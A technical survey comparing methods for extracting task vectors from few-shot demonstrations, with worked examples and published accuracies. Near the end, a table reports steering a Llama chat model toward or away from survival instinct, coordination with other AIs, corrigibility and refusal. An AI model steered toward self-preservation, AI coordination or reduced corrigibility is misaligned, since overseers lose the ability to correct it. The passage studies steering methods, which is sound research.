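# Extracting a task vector from few-shot demonstrations: the main estimators compared

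## What is being estimated, and the steps every method shares

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a large language model to do a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →", a capable model continues with "small". Each complete pair is a demonstration, "big" is the query, and the arrow is the separator token between input and output. Without the demonstrations, the prompt is just "big →", which is called a zero-shot prompt. It doesn't indicate whether the output should be an antonym, a translation, or the rest of a stock phrase.

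A vector added to a model's activations can partly replace few-shot demonstrations. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a set of few-shot antonym prompts. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, averaged them, and added the average at layer 12 while the model processed new words in zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples. The model then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. A more selective procedure in the same paper did better.

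Procedures like these are estimators. Each takes demonstrations and returns a task representation, which is a vector or set of vectors that induces the task when written into the model's activations, a step called injection. The best-known task representation is the task vector from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), which is the activation at the last token of a few-shot prompt, read at one layer. Ilharco and colleagues had earlier coined the term "task vector" for the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its pre-trained starting point. Searches for the term therefore return papers on both objects, though the two bodies of work have little to do with each other.

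### Hidden states, heads and the last token

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits its prompt into tokens and keeps a list of D numbers for each one. This list is the token's hidden state, and D is the model's width. The hidden state passes through L layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the last token,

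$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the MLP's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$, projected up to D numbers. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, which makes 448 separate head outputs at this one position.

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. A hidden state from the middle of the network therefore mixes information about the task with much else, such as the identity of the query word. Reading only the outputs of chosen heads can leave out most of this other information. All the terms in the sum lie in the same D-dimensional space, so outputs of heads from different layers can meaningfully be added. Todd and colleagues do this, relying on an earlier observation that swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changes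 little.

The vector is read at the last token because the model predicts the answer from that position, and it is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt, since each one draws only on itself and earlier positions. In the antonym prompt, the last token is the final arrow. In the template that Todd and colleagues used, which labels inputs "Q:" and outputs "A:", it is the colon after the last "A". *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also tested function vectors read at other tokens in the prompt and found that effective ones tended to appear only at colons that follow an "A".

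### Addition and replacement

There are two ways to inject a vector $v$ at layer $\ell$. Addition sets $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$, where the scale $\alpha$ controls the strength. Todd and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, try a range of layers and scales and report the best accuracy. Replacement sets $h_\ell \leftarrow v$ and discards the previous value of $h_\ell$.

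Addition keeps whatever information about the query the last token's hidden state contained by layer $\ell$, and the result depends on how long $v$ is relative to $h_\ell$. Replacement erases that information. The later layers must then read the query from its own position through attention, which still works because the patch leaves that position unchanged. Hendel and colleagues note that the token under the patch could be anything, since the patch overrides it. Replacement has no strength to tune, but $v$ has to substitute for the whole hidden state, which a difference between two hidden states or a sum of ten head outputs would do poorly.

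A single formula covers both cases. In implicit in-context learning (I2CL), the method of Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, each layer computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell \bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell \bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell m_\ell)$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP outputs for the current query, and the barred terms are the same outputs averaged over the demonstrations. Setting every $\lambda$ to 0 and every $\beta$ to 1 recovers the unmodified model. Raising a $\lambda$ while its $\beta$ stays at 1 adds the averaged output to that component's current output, and setting $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ replaces the current output with the average.

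The state vector of Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, is close to that last setting. It replaces the attention outputs at the last separator in the first several layers and leaves the MLPs alone. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) instead describes its state-vector baseline as adding the stored activations. This is probably loose wording, since the baseline was run with the official code, but the discrepancy is worth checking before comparing published numbers.

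### The quantity behind the estimators

Hendel and colleagues give the clearest statement of what a task vector is supposed to be. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the model's output on the two together. In general T could use S and x in any way whatever, for instance by looking up the demonstration most similar to the query. Their proposal is that ICL has a simpler form:

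$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

In the transformer, the first $\ell$ layers at the last arrow compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ(S). The remaining layers apply the rule encoded in θ(S) to the query, without using S again.

An ordinary forward pass does not keep these parts separate, because the last arrow can attend to both S and x at every layer. Hendel and colleagues separate them in two steps. First, they run the demonstrations with a dummy query, an arbitrary input such as "Plum", and take the arrow's hidden state after layer $\ell$ as θ. Then they run the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replace the arrow's hidden state at layer $\ell$ with θ. Blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy worked poorly in their tests.

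The decomposition assumes that θ does not depend on the query. Using a dummy query removes any dependence on the real query but makes θ depend on the dummy, and the natural remedy is to average over prompts with different queries. The decomposition also assumes that one vector is enough. Hendel and colleagues say that harder tasks may need a more elaborate parameterization, and Kwon and colleagues found that at the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fixed vector averaged 55.72% on eight classification tasks, compared with 75.21% for a vector computed from each query.

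θ(S) does depend on which demonstrations went in. Wang and colleagues approximated the function vector of a whole prompt by a weighted sum of vectors, each extracted with attention restricted to one demonstration and the query. The fit was close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures something similar for task vectors read from the hidden state. If this is right, θ(S) behaves much like a weighted sample mean, and there are two things one might want to estimate: the vector for one particular set of demonstrations, or its average over many sets. Hendel and colleagues' procedure targets the first. Todd and colleagues target the second, with 100 ten-shot prompts per task. Someone with only five labelled examples can attempt the first but has very little material for the second.

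### The shared template

Almost every estimator comes down to the same five choices:

1. which prompts to run;
2. where in the model to read activations;
3. what, if anything, to subtract from them;
4. how to aggregate the results;
5. where to write the outcome, and whether by addition or replacement.

The antonym experiment uses few-shot antonym prompts, takes the last-token hidden state at layer 12, subtracts nothing, averages over prompts, and adds the result at layer 12. The table describes the main estimators by the same steps. D is the model's width, L its number of layers, and K the number of early layers that a state vector covers.

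| Estimator | Prompts run | Reads | Subtracts | Aggregates by | Writes | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector, single prompt | One few-shot prompt with a dummy query | Last-token hidden state, one layer | Nothing | No aggregation | Replaces the hidden state, same layer | D |
| Task vector, averaged | Many few-shot prompts | Last-token hidden state, one layer | Nothing | Mean over prompts | Adds, same layer | D |
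| In-context vector (ICV) | The two halves of each demonstration, separately | Last-token hidden state, every layer | One half from the other | First principal direction | Adds with a chosen strength, every layer | DL |
| Function vector (FV) | Many few-shot prompts, plus shuffled-label prompts for ranking heads | Attention head outputs, last token | Nothing | Mean over prompts, then sum over the top-ranked heads | Adds, one layer near L/3 | D |
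| State vector | Few-shot prompt with a dummy query | Attention outputs at a separator, first K layers | Nothing | Concatenation over layers, optionally after a mean over separators | Replaces attention outputs, same layers | DK |
| I2CL | Each demonstration alone | Attention and MLP outputs, last token, every layer | Nothing | Mean over demonstrations | Mixes into every layer and position with fitted scales | 2DL, plus 4L scales |
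| Learned task vector | Training examples of the task | Nothing | Nothing | Gradient descent on the probability of correct answers | At a site fixed before training | D per site |
| Linear task vector | Unlabelled queries, with and without demonstrations | Last-token hidden state, final layer | Zero-shot state from few-shot state | Ridge regression | Adds at the final layer, a new vector for each query | D² |

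In the literature, "task vector" covers both the single-prompt and the averaged version; *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), for instance, describes the average over several prompts as the typical procedure. Liu and colleagues designed the in-context vector for open-ended generation, where the two halves of a demonstration might be a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. The learned task vector, the subject of *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), is the only one that is trained instead of read from the activations.

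The "vector" in these names often refers to several vectors. An in-context vector is usually L separate vectors, one for each layer, and a state vector is K vectors concatenated. The "context vector" of I2CL is a set of 2L vectors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use the term loosely. A result can therefore be credited to "a single direction" only when the method stores just D numbers.

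All of these methods need little storage in absolute terms. Llama 2 7B has a width D of 4,096 and L = 32 layers, so a task vector or function vector takes 4,096 numbers, an in-context vector 131,072 and I2CL 262,144. Ordinary few-shot prompting with cached demonstrations stores 2MDL numbers, where M is the number of demonstration tokens, because each token leaves a key and a value in every layer. I2CL therefore takes about as much storage as one cached token. The linear task vector needs a full D-by-D matrix of nearly 17 million numbers, as many as 64 cached tokens. That can be more than the cached demonstrations take if they are only a few word pairs.

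### The two standard tests

Nobody has a true θ to compare an estimate with, so researchers judge an estimator by how its output affects the model's behavior. The usual measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the representation is injected into prompts that contain only a query. The other standard test is shuffled-label accuracy, which uses prompts that look like few-shot prompts but have randomly reassigned outputs ("hot → short, tall → late, early → cold, big →"), so they no longer show the task. Accuracy without injection is the floor for each test, and few-shot accuracy with correct demonstrations is the reference.

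The two can give very different impressions of the same vector. These are the averages that Todd and colleagues report for GPT-J on six word-level tasks:

| Injected into GPT-J | Shuffled-label accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Averaged task vector | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The averaged task vector raises accuracy by 40 points on shuffled-label prompts but by only 4 on zero-shot prompts. This is probably because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer, so the vector only has to supply the mapping. On a zero-shot prompt, it has to supply everything. Accuracy on shuffled-label prompts is also high without the vector because, as Todd and colleagues acknowledge, a model can guess some tasks even from wrong labels. Zero-shot accuracy is the harder and more informative test.

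Scoring rules also vary. Todd and colleagues keep only test queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so their percentages are roughly the share of few-shot performance recovered. Removing this filter changed the results little. When an answer spans several tokens, they score only the first. Neither the filter nor first-token scoring suits tasks without a single right answer. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) uses both for tasks such as antonyms and capitals, but for detoxification and sentiment transfer it uses classifiers to judge the model's zero-shot output.

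The floor, which is the model's accuracy with no injection, deserves the most attention. Kwon and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on eight classification benchmarks where the model only has to choose among a few permitted labels. Its accuracy was 63.48% with no injection, 70.75% with a task vector and 82.66% with demonstrations. The task vector reached 86% of few-shot accuracy but closed only 38% of the gap between the floor and few-shot accuracy. Hendel and colleagues also report keeping 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy, but the floor on their tasks was 10 to 20%, so the vector closed roughly four fifths of the gap.

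## Averaging last-token hidden states

The simplest way to get a task representation is to copy the hidden state at the last token of a few-shot prompt, or average it over many such prompts. This needs no training, and one forward pass is enough for a first attempt. Confusingly, papers that cite the same source for their task vectors inject them in different ways.

### The procedure

For the antonym task, the steps are as follows.

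1. Write one or more few-shot prompts and end each with a dummy query and a separator, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, thick →".
2. Run the model on each prompt and store the hidden state of the last arrow after layer $\ell$. One pass yields the states for all layers, so it makes sense to keep them all.
3. If there are several prompts, average the stored states separately for each layer.
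4. Run the model on a new query and an arrow ("big →"), write the vector into the arrow's hidden state after the same layer $\ell$, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Repeat step 4 for each layer on held-out examples and keep the layer with the highest accuracy.

With demonstrations $S_i$ and dummy query $x'_i$ in prompt $i$, the vector is

$$\theta_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell([S_i, x'_i])$$

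Hendel and colleagues use a single prompt, so n = 1.

The prompt ends with a dummy query because the last arrow can attend to everything before it. If the prompt ended with "big →", the query the model must answer later, the arrow's state at layer $\ell$ might already contain part of the answer "small". Patching that state into a new prompt would only test whether the model can finish a computation that it started with access to the demonstrations. If the prompt ends with "thick →" instead, any partial answer belongs to the wrong word. Blocking attention to the query probably worked poorly for Hendel and colleagues because an arrow that can attend only to finished pairs, with no input of its own, is unlike anything the model was trained on.

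Averaging removes most of the dummy query's trace, but only if the dummy varies between prompts. If every prompt ends with "thick →", the trace of "thick" is the same each time and remains in the mean. Todd and colleagues use ordinary queries from the dataset instead of dummies, and these vary, so averaging removes most of their traces too. They average only over prompts that the model answers correctly.

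### Replacing the state, adding the mean, adding the difference

Hendel and colleagues replace the hidden state at the arrow token with the vector from one prompt. Todd and colleagues add the mean over many prompts, which they call the layer average, to the existing state. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* cites Hendel and colleagues for its "vanilla" baseline but defines it differently. It subtracts the zero-shot state from the few-shot state and adds the result to the zero-shot prompt's hidden state.

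A two-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose three few-shot prompts give the hidden states (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0), while a typical zero-shot prompt gives (4, 0). The first coordinate is 4 for every prompt, plus 1 if the prompt demonstrates the task. The second coordinate holds information about the query. The mean few-shot state is (5, 0), and subtracting the typical zero-shot state leaves (1, 0). Suppose also that a new zero-shot prompt has the state (4, 0.5).

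| Intervention | Calculation | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the first prompt's state | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Replace with the mean | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Add the raw mean | (4, 0.5) + (5, 0) | (9, 0.5) |
| Add the difference | (4, 0.5) + (1, 0) | (5, 0.5) |

Adding the difference supplies the missing task unit and leaves the query information unchanged. Replacement also sets the first coordinate correctly, but it overwrites the query's 0.5 with whatever value the vector contained.

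Adding the raw mean to the new state adds the part that all prompts share a second time. This part makes up 4 of the 5 units added, so it doubles to 8, while the task contributes only 1. Transformer layers normalize the hidden state before they use it, so proportions matter more than absolute size, and the doubled shared part dilutes both the task and the query.

The vanilla baseline is equivalent to replacing the zero-shot state with the few-shot state, because it subtracts the zero-shot state of the same query it is tested on. In the example, the difference is (5, 1) − (4, 0.5) = (1, 0.5), and adding this to (4, 0.5) returns (5, 1), the state of the few-shot prompt. A footnote in the paper describes the operation as patching. The method differs from replacement only if the subtracted state comes from other queries or from an average over them, as in the table.

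The vanilla baseline's results therefore reflect the effect of replacing the hidden state. At layer 16 of Llama3.1-8B, the baseline averaged 37.80% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with just under 80% for few-shot prompting. When the same kind of patch was applied to prompts that still had their demonstrations, accuracy was 56.12%. The model still had access to the task in those prompts, so most of the loss probably came from overwriting the arrow token's information about its own query with information about a different query.

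Averaging can also be combined with replacement. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), a study of prompts that mix several tasks, uses Hendel and colleagues' definition of a task vector but averages the last-token state over 100 prompts of 60 demonstrations each. It patches the mean into queries without demonstrations and picks the layer by accuracy on 100 such queries. Anyone comparing published "task vector" results has to check how many prompts were used to compute the vector and how it was inserted into the model.

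The same work offers some evidence that averaging these states is reasonable. When prompts mixed demonstrations of two tasks, the vectors from Llama-3 8B lay roughly on the line between the two tasks' vectors, at least in a two-dimensional projection. Patching in a weighted mix of two task vectors led the model to give some probability to both tasks' answers, though it gave more to irrelevant outputs than it did with a mixed prompt. By the same logic, off-task prompts in the pool would probably pull the mean toward whatever task they show.

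### Subtracting what all prompts share

The doubling in the example has a counterpart in real models. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, split each activation into three parts:

$$h_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

Here $f$ is the direction for the behavior, $b$ is an offset common to all of the model's activations, and $v_i$ is noise specific to one piece of text. If the $v_i$ are independent and average to zero, the mean over many prompts tends to $\alpha f + b$, so adding prompts reduces the noise but not the offset. In the two-dimensional example, $b$ is (4, 0), $\alpha f$ is (1, 0) and the second coordinate is $v_i$.

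Their remedy, mean-centring, estimates $b$ as the average activation over a sample of general training text and subtracts it. Subtracting zero-shot states has the same purpose but differs slightly, because those states share the query format with the few-shot prompts.

One of their tests shows the offset. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary words that best matched each average. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy vector matched words like "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector matched words like "victorious" and "triumph".

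They then applied mean-centring to the layer average in GPT-J, on the six word-level tasks of Todd and colleagues. Adding the raw mean at layer 15 gave 29.2% zero-shot accuracy, and adding the centred mean gave 45.7%. Most of the improvement came from the country-to-capital and English-to-French tasks. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset did not seem to predict whether centring would help there.

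Todd and colleagues' earlier figure for the raw mean on these tasks was only 9.5%, but they added the mean at layer 9, where they evaluated function vectors. Given the 29.2% result, that choice of layer probably explains much of the layer average's apparent weakness.

One might hope to fix the raw mean by shrinking it instead. This works in the two-dimensional example, since 0.2 × (5, 0) = (1, 0), but only because the example puts the shared part and the task part on the same axis. If $f$ and $b$ point in different directions, no single scale can keep one and remove the other. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, provide a test of this, because they searched for the best layer and scale for the raw and the centred mean alike. These are their zero-shot accuracies for GPT-J:

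| Task | Raw mean | Centred mean | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalize | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

Centring helped on all five tasks even with a tuned scale, and nearly doubled accuracy on two of them. The uncentred mean's 20.5% on antonyms is close to the 24.3% that Todd and colleagues obtained at layer 12. Two independent tests had the same outcome, so there is little reason to add an uncentred mean, although both tests used GPT-J and much the same tasks.

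The last column uses the same hidden states in another way. Postmus and Abreu stack the n states as the rows of a matrix $X$, compute $R = X^\top X / n$, and form the matrix

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

which they call a conceptor; here $\alpha$ is a tuning parameter. At injection they set $h_\ell \leftarrow \beta\, C h_\ell$ with a scale $\beta$. Multiplying by $C$ largely preserves the directions in which the few-shot states are large and shrinks the rest, so it reshapes the state of the current query instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. Centring changed the conceptor's accuracy by less than 4 points on every task.

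The conceptor's lead suggests that averaging discards usable information about how the states vary. But $C$ has D² entries, about 17 million for GPT-J, and needs more prompts to estimate well. All three columns show the best result of a search over settings, which inflates the conceptor's results somewhat more because it has one more setting to tune.

### What a single prompt achieves

Hendel and colleagues tested replacement with a vector from a single prompt on 18 tasks and seven models: LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. The tasks cover letters and lists (a → b), word translation, grammar (go → going) and factual knowledge (France → Paris). Every answer is a single token. The researchers picked the layer on a development set.

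The full data support the headline result that the task vector achieves 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy. For LLaMA 13B, accuracy across the 18 tasks averages 15% with no vector, 79% with the task vector and 87% with demonstrations. But results differ greatly between tasks, as this selection shows. Each cell gives accuracy with no vector, with the task vector, and with demonstrations.

| Task | LLaMA 13B | Pythia 2.8B |
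|---|---|---|
| First item of a list | 0.77 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Next letter | 0.31 / 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.42 / 0.86 / 0.90 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 / 0.34 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.22 / 0.48 |
| Present to past | 0.01 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.80 / 0.92 |
| Spanish to English | 0.29 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.08 / 0.76 / 0.82 |
| English to Spanish | 0.05 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.76 |

Returning the first item of a list is a poor test of task vectors because both models mostly do it without demonstrations. The vector for translation into Spanish fails on Pythia 2.8B. The model can do the task with demonstrations, but the vector recovers only a quarter of the gap between its performance with and without them. The vector for translation from Spanish works nearly as well as demonstrations. The two larger Pythia models show the same asymmetry, but it is smaller.

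Small differences between these scores are not worth interpreting. Every task-vector score is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test queries per task. With that many queries, a score of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points. The vector's apparent advantage over demonstrations on "next letter" in LLaMA 13B is within that error.

GPT-J reached 68% on antonyms with a patched task vector in tests by Hendel and colleagues, and 24.3% with an added layer average in tests by Todd and colleagues. These results can't show whether replacing a hidden state works better than adding to it, because the word lists and prompt templates differ, and GPT-J already scored 43% on Hendel and colleagues' list with no vector.

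#### Stability across prompts

If a single-prompt vector represents the task, it should not depend much on the demonstrations and dummy query used to extract it. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, changing both each time. In a t-SNE plot, which projects high-dimensional points into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbors together, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, with tasks from the same category near one another. Such plots can exaggerate how distinct clusters are, but the distances between the original vectors were also smaller within a task than between tasks.

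Vectors from the same task cluster together, so a single prompt already gives a vector in the right region. This helps when only a few demonstrations are available. The clustering doesn't show that everything these vectors share is useful, because the clusters would look much the same if part of the shared information were the type of input word.

#### Conflicting demonstrations

In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the later layers can attend to the demonstrations directly and might not need θ. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector of another. With demonstrations of the past tense (go → went) and a vector for the gerund (go → going), the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. It followed the vector for "first item" over demonstrations of "last item" 78% of the time, and the vector for uppercase over demonstrations of "next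 letter" 77% of the time.

So the state at the last arrow can override demonstrations that are still in the prompt. This is strong evidence that the later layers use that state, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else, because the patch also erased any information from the real demonstrations that had accumulated at the arrow by that layer. The published figures give only accuracy on the injected task, so it is also unclear how many of the remaining answers followed the demonstrations.

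#### Reading the vector as words

Hendel and colleagues also projected task vectors onto the model's vocabulary. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the top tokens for the same task were fragments and function words such as "in", "and" and "the", even though the vector raised accuracy from 14% to 68%. A projection that doesn't reveal the task is therefore no reason to discard a vector.

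### When the rule stays at the label tokens

This approach assumes that the last token's hidden state encodes the task's rule. For some tasks it apparently doesn't, and then improving the average or choosing a better layer won't help.

Patching experiments on LLaMA suggest that information about each demonstration first collects at the position of its output (label) token, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". Each of these positions then holds a local task vector. In factual-knowledge tasks, the local vectors converge in later layers into one global vector, and patching it into a zero-shot prompt gives accuracy comparable to few-shot prompting. In categorization tasks, where the model can infer the rule only from several demonstrations together, the local vectors don't converge, and no single global vector seems to exist.

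The difference makes sense because tasks vary in how much one demonstration reveals. "France → Paris" is nearly enough to identify the task, but when the task is to sort items into groups A and B by an unstated criterion, one labeled item reveals almost nothing.

Ablation results also support this. In a knowledge task, zeroing the label positions had no visible effect until it covered every demonstration, as expected if each position held the whole rule. In the categorization task, accuracy fell gradually as the zeroing covered more positions, which suggests that each held only part of the rule. In layers 8 to 16, patching in local vectors from more demonstrations also had a stronger effect.

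Todd and colleagues found independent support for the first half of this account. The ten attention heads in GPT-J with the largest causal effect on the tasks they tested attend mainly to the output tokens of the demonstrations, so these heads pick up the task information there and carry it to the last token.

Nearly all of the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues used can be identified from one or two example pairs, so this limits how far their results generalize but does not contradict them.

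Checking for this kind of failure takes little compute. If demonstrations work well but patching in the averaged vector leaves accuracy near the floor at every layer, the rule may be spread over the label positions. Representing such a task would require several vectors, one per demonstration, stored at positions that later layers can read.

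## Taking the principal direction of paired differences

An average of hidden states keeps whatever the prompts have in common, so isolating the task requires a subtraction. The in-context vector (ICV), introduced by Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou, subtracts the hidden state of each demonstration's input from that of its output, then takes the first principal direction of these differences. Averaging the differences would be simpler, and published test results conflict on which method works better.

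### The procedure

Suppose one demonstration is "What idiot wrote this? → Who wrote this?".

1. Run the model on the input alone, then on the output alone.
2. Store the last token's hidden state after every layer, and stack the L states into one long vector of DL numbers. Call it $h(x_i)$ for the input and $h(y_i)$ for the output.
3. Subtract to get one difference per demonstration, $d_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i)$.
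4. Find the unit vector $v$ that lines up best with the n differences.
5. Cut $v$ back into L pieces and add each piece, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the hidden state of every token at its own layer.

All four inventors of the method also worked on a later paper that restates the objective in step 4. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, choose

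$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

After adding the vector, they also restore each hidden state to its original length:

$$h \leftarrow (h + \alpha v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h + \alpha v\|}$$

Their reason for adding a vector comes from how attention works. When a prompt precedes a query, the attention output at the query is a weighted average of the output from attending only to the prompt and the output from attending only to the query. The prompt therefore shifts the output away from its zero-shot value. The size and direction of this shift depend on the query, but an in-context vector approximates it with the same shift for every query and token.

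The effect of a given strength $\alpha$ depends on whether the layers are stacked. The whole stack has length 1, so if 32 layers had equal shares, each layer's piece would have length $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. Running step 4 separately in each layer gives pieces of length 1, which makes the same $\alpha$ almost six times as strong. A published strength is therefore a useful starting point only for an implementation that handles the layers the same way.

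### Centred and uncentred PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) normally starts by subtracting the mean from the data. The objective above has no such step, and for paired differences this matters a great deal. With $\bar d$ as the mean of the differences,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2 = (v \cdot \bar d)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(v \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2$$

The first term on the right is large when $v$ points along the average shift, and the second is large when $v$ points in a direction where the demonstrations differ from one another. Uncentred PCA maximizes their sum. Centred PCA drops the first term, which measures the shift.

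For example, three demonstrations might have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), where the first coordinate is politeness and the second is something incidental, such as formality. The mean is (3, 0). The squared projections onto (1, 0) add up to 27 and those onto (0, 1) to only 2, so uncentred PCA returns (1, 0). This is the right direction, but the length of 3 is lost. Subtracting the mean first leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so centred PCA returns (0, 1). This direction is at right angles to the shift, so injecting it would change the text's formality but not its politeness.

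Other made-up differences give different results:

| Differences | Mean | Uncentred PCA | Centred PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (3, 4), (3, −4), (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 4), (3, 4), (5, 4) | (3, 4) | (0.64, 0.77) | (1, 0) |

In the second row, the incidental variation is large enough that uncentred PCA also gives the wrong direction. In the third, the demonstrations differ only in how strongly they show the task, so the variation lies along the shift and centred PCA still finds it. In the last row, every pair also differs by the same irrelevant 4 units of formality. The mean and uncentred PCA both include this constant, and only centred PCA removes it.

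Uncentred PCA is closely related to the mean. Its direction $v$ is a weighted sum of the differences, with each $d_i$ weighted in proportion to $v \cdot d_i$, so demonstrations with long differences count for more. In centred PCA the weights sum to zero, which makes the direction a contrast between some demonstrations and others. With two demonstrations, the centred direction runs from one difference to the other, and with one it is undefined.

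#### Fixing the sign and the length

If $v$ maximizes the sum of squared projections, so does $-v$. Software may return either, and the wrong one would make the model's text more toxic. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering library EasySteer, project all the hidden states onto $v$ and compare the average for the outputs with the average for the inputs. If the outputs have the lower average, they flip the sign of $v$.

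The gap between those two averages is $v \cdot \bar d$, so the check tests whether $v$ points the same way as the mean difference. For centred PCA in the first row of the table, the gap is exactly zero, so the check can't determine the sign. A gap close to zero, relative to the length of $\bar d$, is a good reason to discard the vector.

PCA also discards the length of the shift. To restore it, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines several principal directions, weighted by the variance each explains, and rescales the result to the length of the mean difference.

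EasySteer offers two versions of PCA whose names are easy to misread. "Diff PCA" runs on the differences, so a PCA routine that subtracts the mean will remove the shift. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its halves, which leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. These points average to zero, and their first principal direction is the same as that of the uncentred differences, which is the direction that the objective of Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou finds. Any PCA routine will return this direction if it is given every difference along with its negative.

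### The argument for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, begin with an ideal case in which the output's hidden state always equals the input's hidden state plus a constant vector $v^*$. Every difference then equals $v^*$, and so does their mean. Centred PCA cannot recover a direction because the differences don't vary. Uncentred PCA would recover the direction of $v^*$, so this part of the argument applies only to centred PCA.

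Their theorem covers the general case. For any distribution of pairs with finite means, the vector that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(y) - h(x) - v\|^2$$

is the mean difference. The proof sets the gradient, $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h(y) - h(x)]$, to zero. This is the familiar fact that the mean minimizes squared error, and how much it matters depends on whether squared error is the right target. A vector that brings hidden states as close as possible to their counterparts need not have the largest effect on the model's output.

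Im and Li then compared the estimators on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The two prompts in each pair contained the same two-option question, but one ended with the letter of the desired answer and the other with the letter of the undesired answer. They injected every vector at layer 13 and chose a multiplier for each on a validation set. The table shows the percentage of test questions for which the model gave the desired answer, with the vector added (higher is better) and subtracted (lower is better).

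| Behavior | Mean difference, added | Mean difference, subtracted | PCA of differences, added | PCA of differences, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 10 | 48 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 16 | 68 | 48 |
| One-box tendency | 64 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Refusal | 90 | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 12 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 18 | 58 | 30 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 28 | 56 | 48 |

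On average, reversing the mean difference moves the score by 57 points, and reversing the PCA vector moves it by 13. For refusal, the score is 64% with the PCA vector in either direction, so the vector has essentially no effect on that behavior. PCA may fail because the two kinds of answer can differ along a line nearly perpendicular to the principal direction, as they do in a plot of the corrigibility data and in the first row of the worked example.

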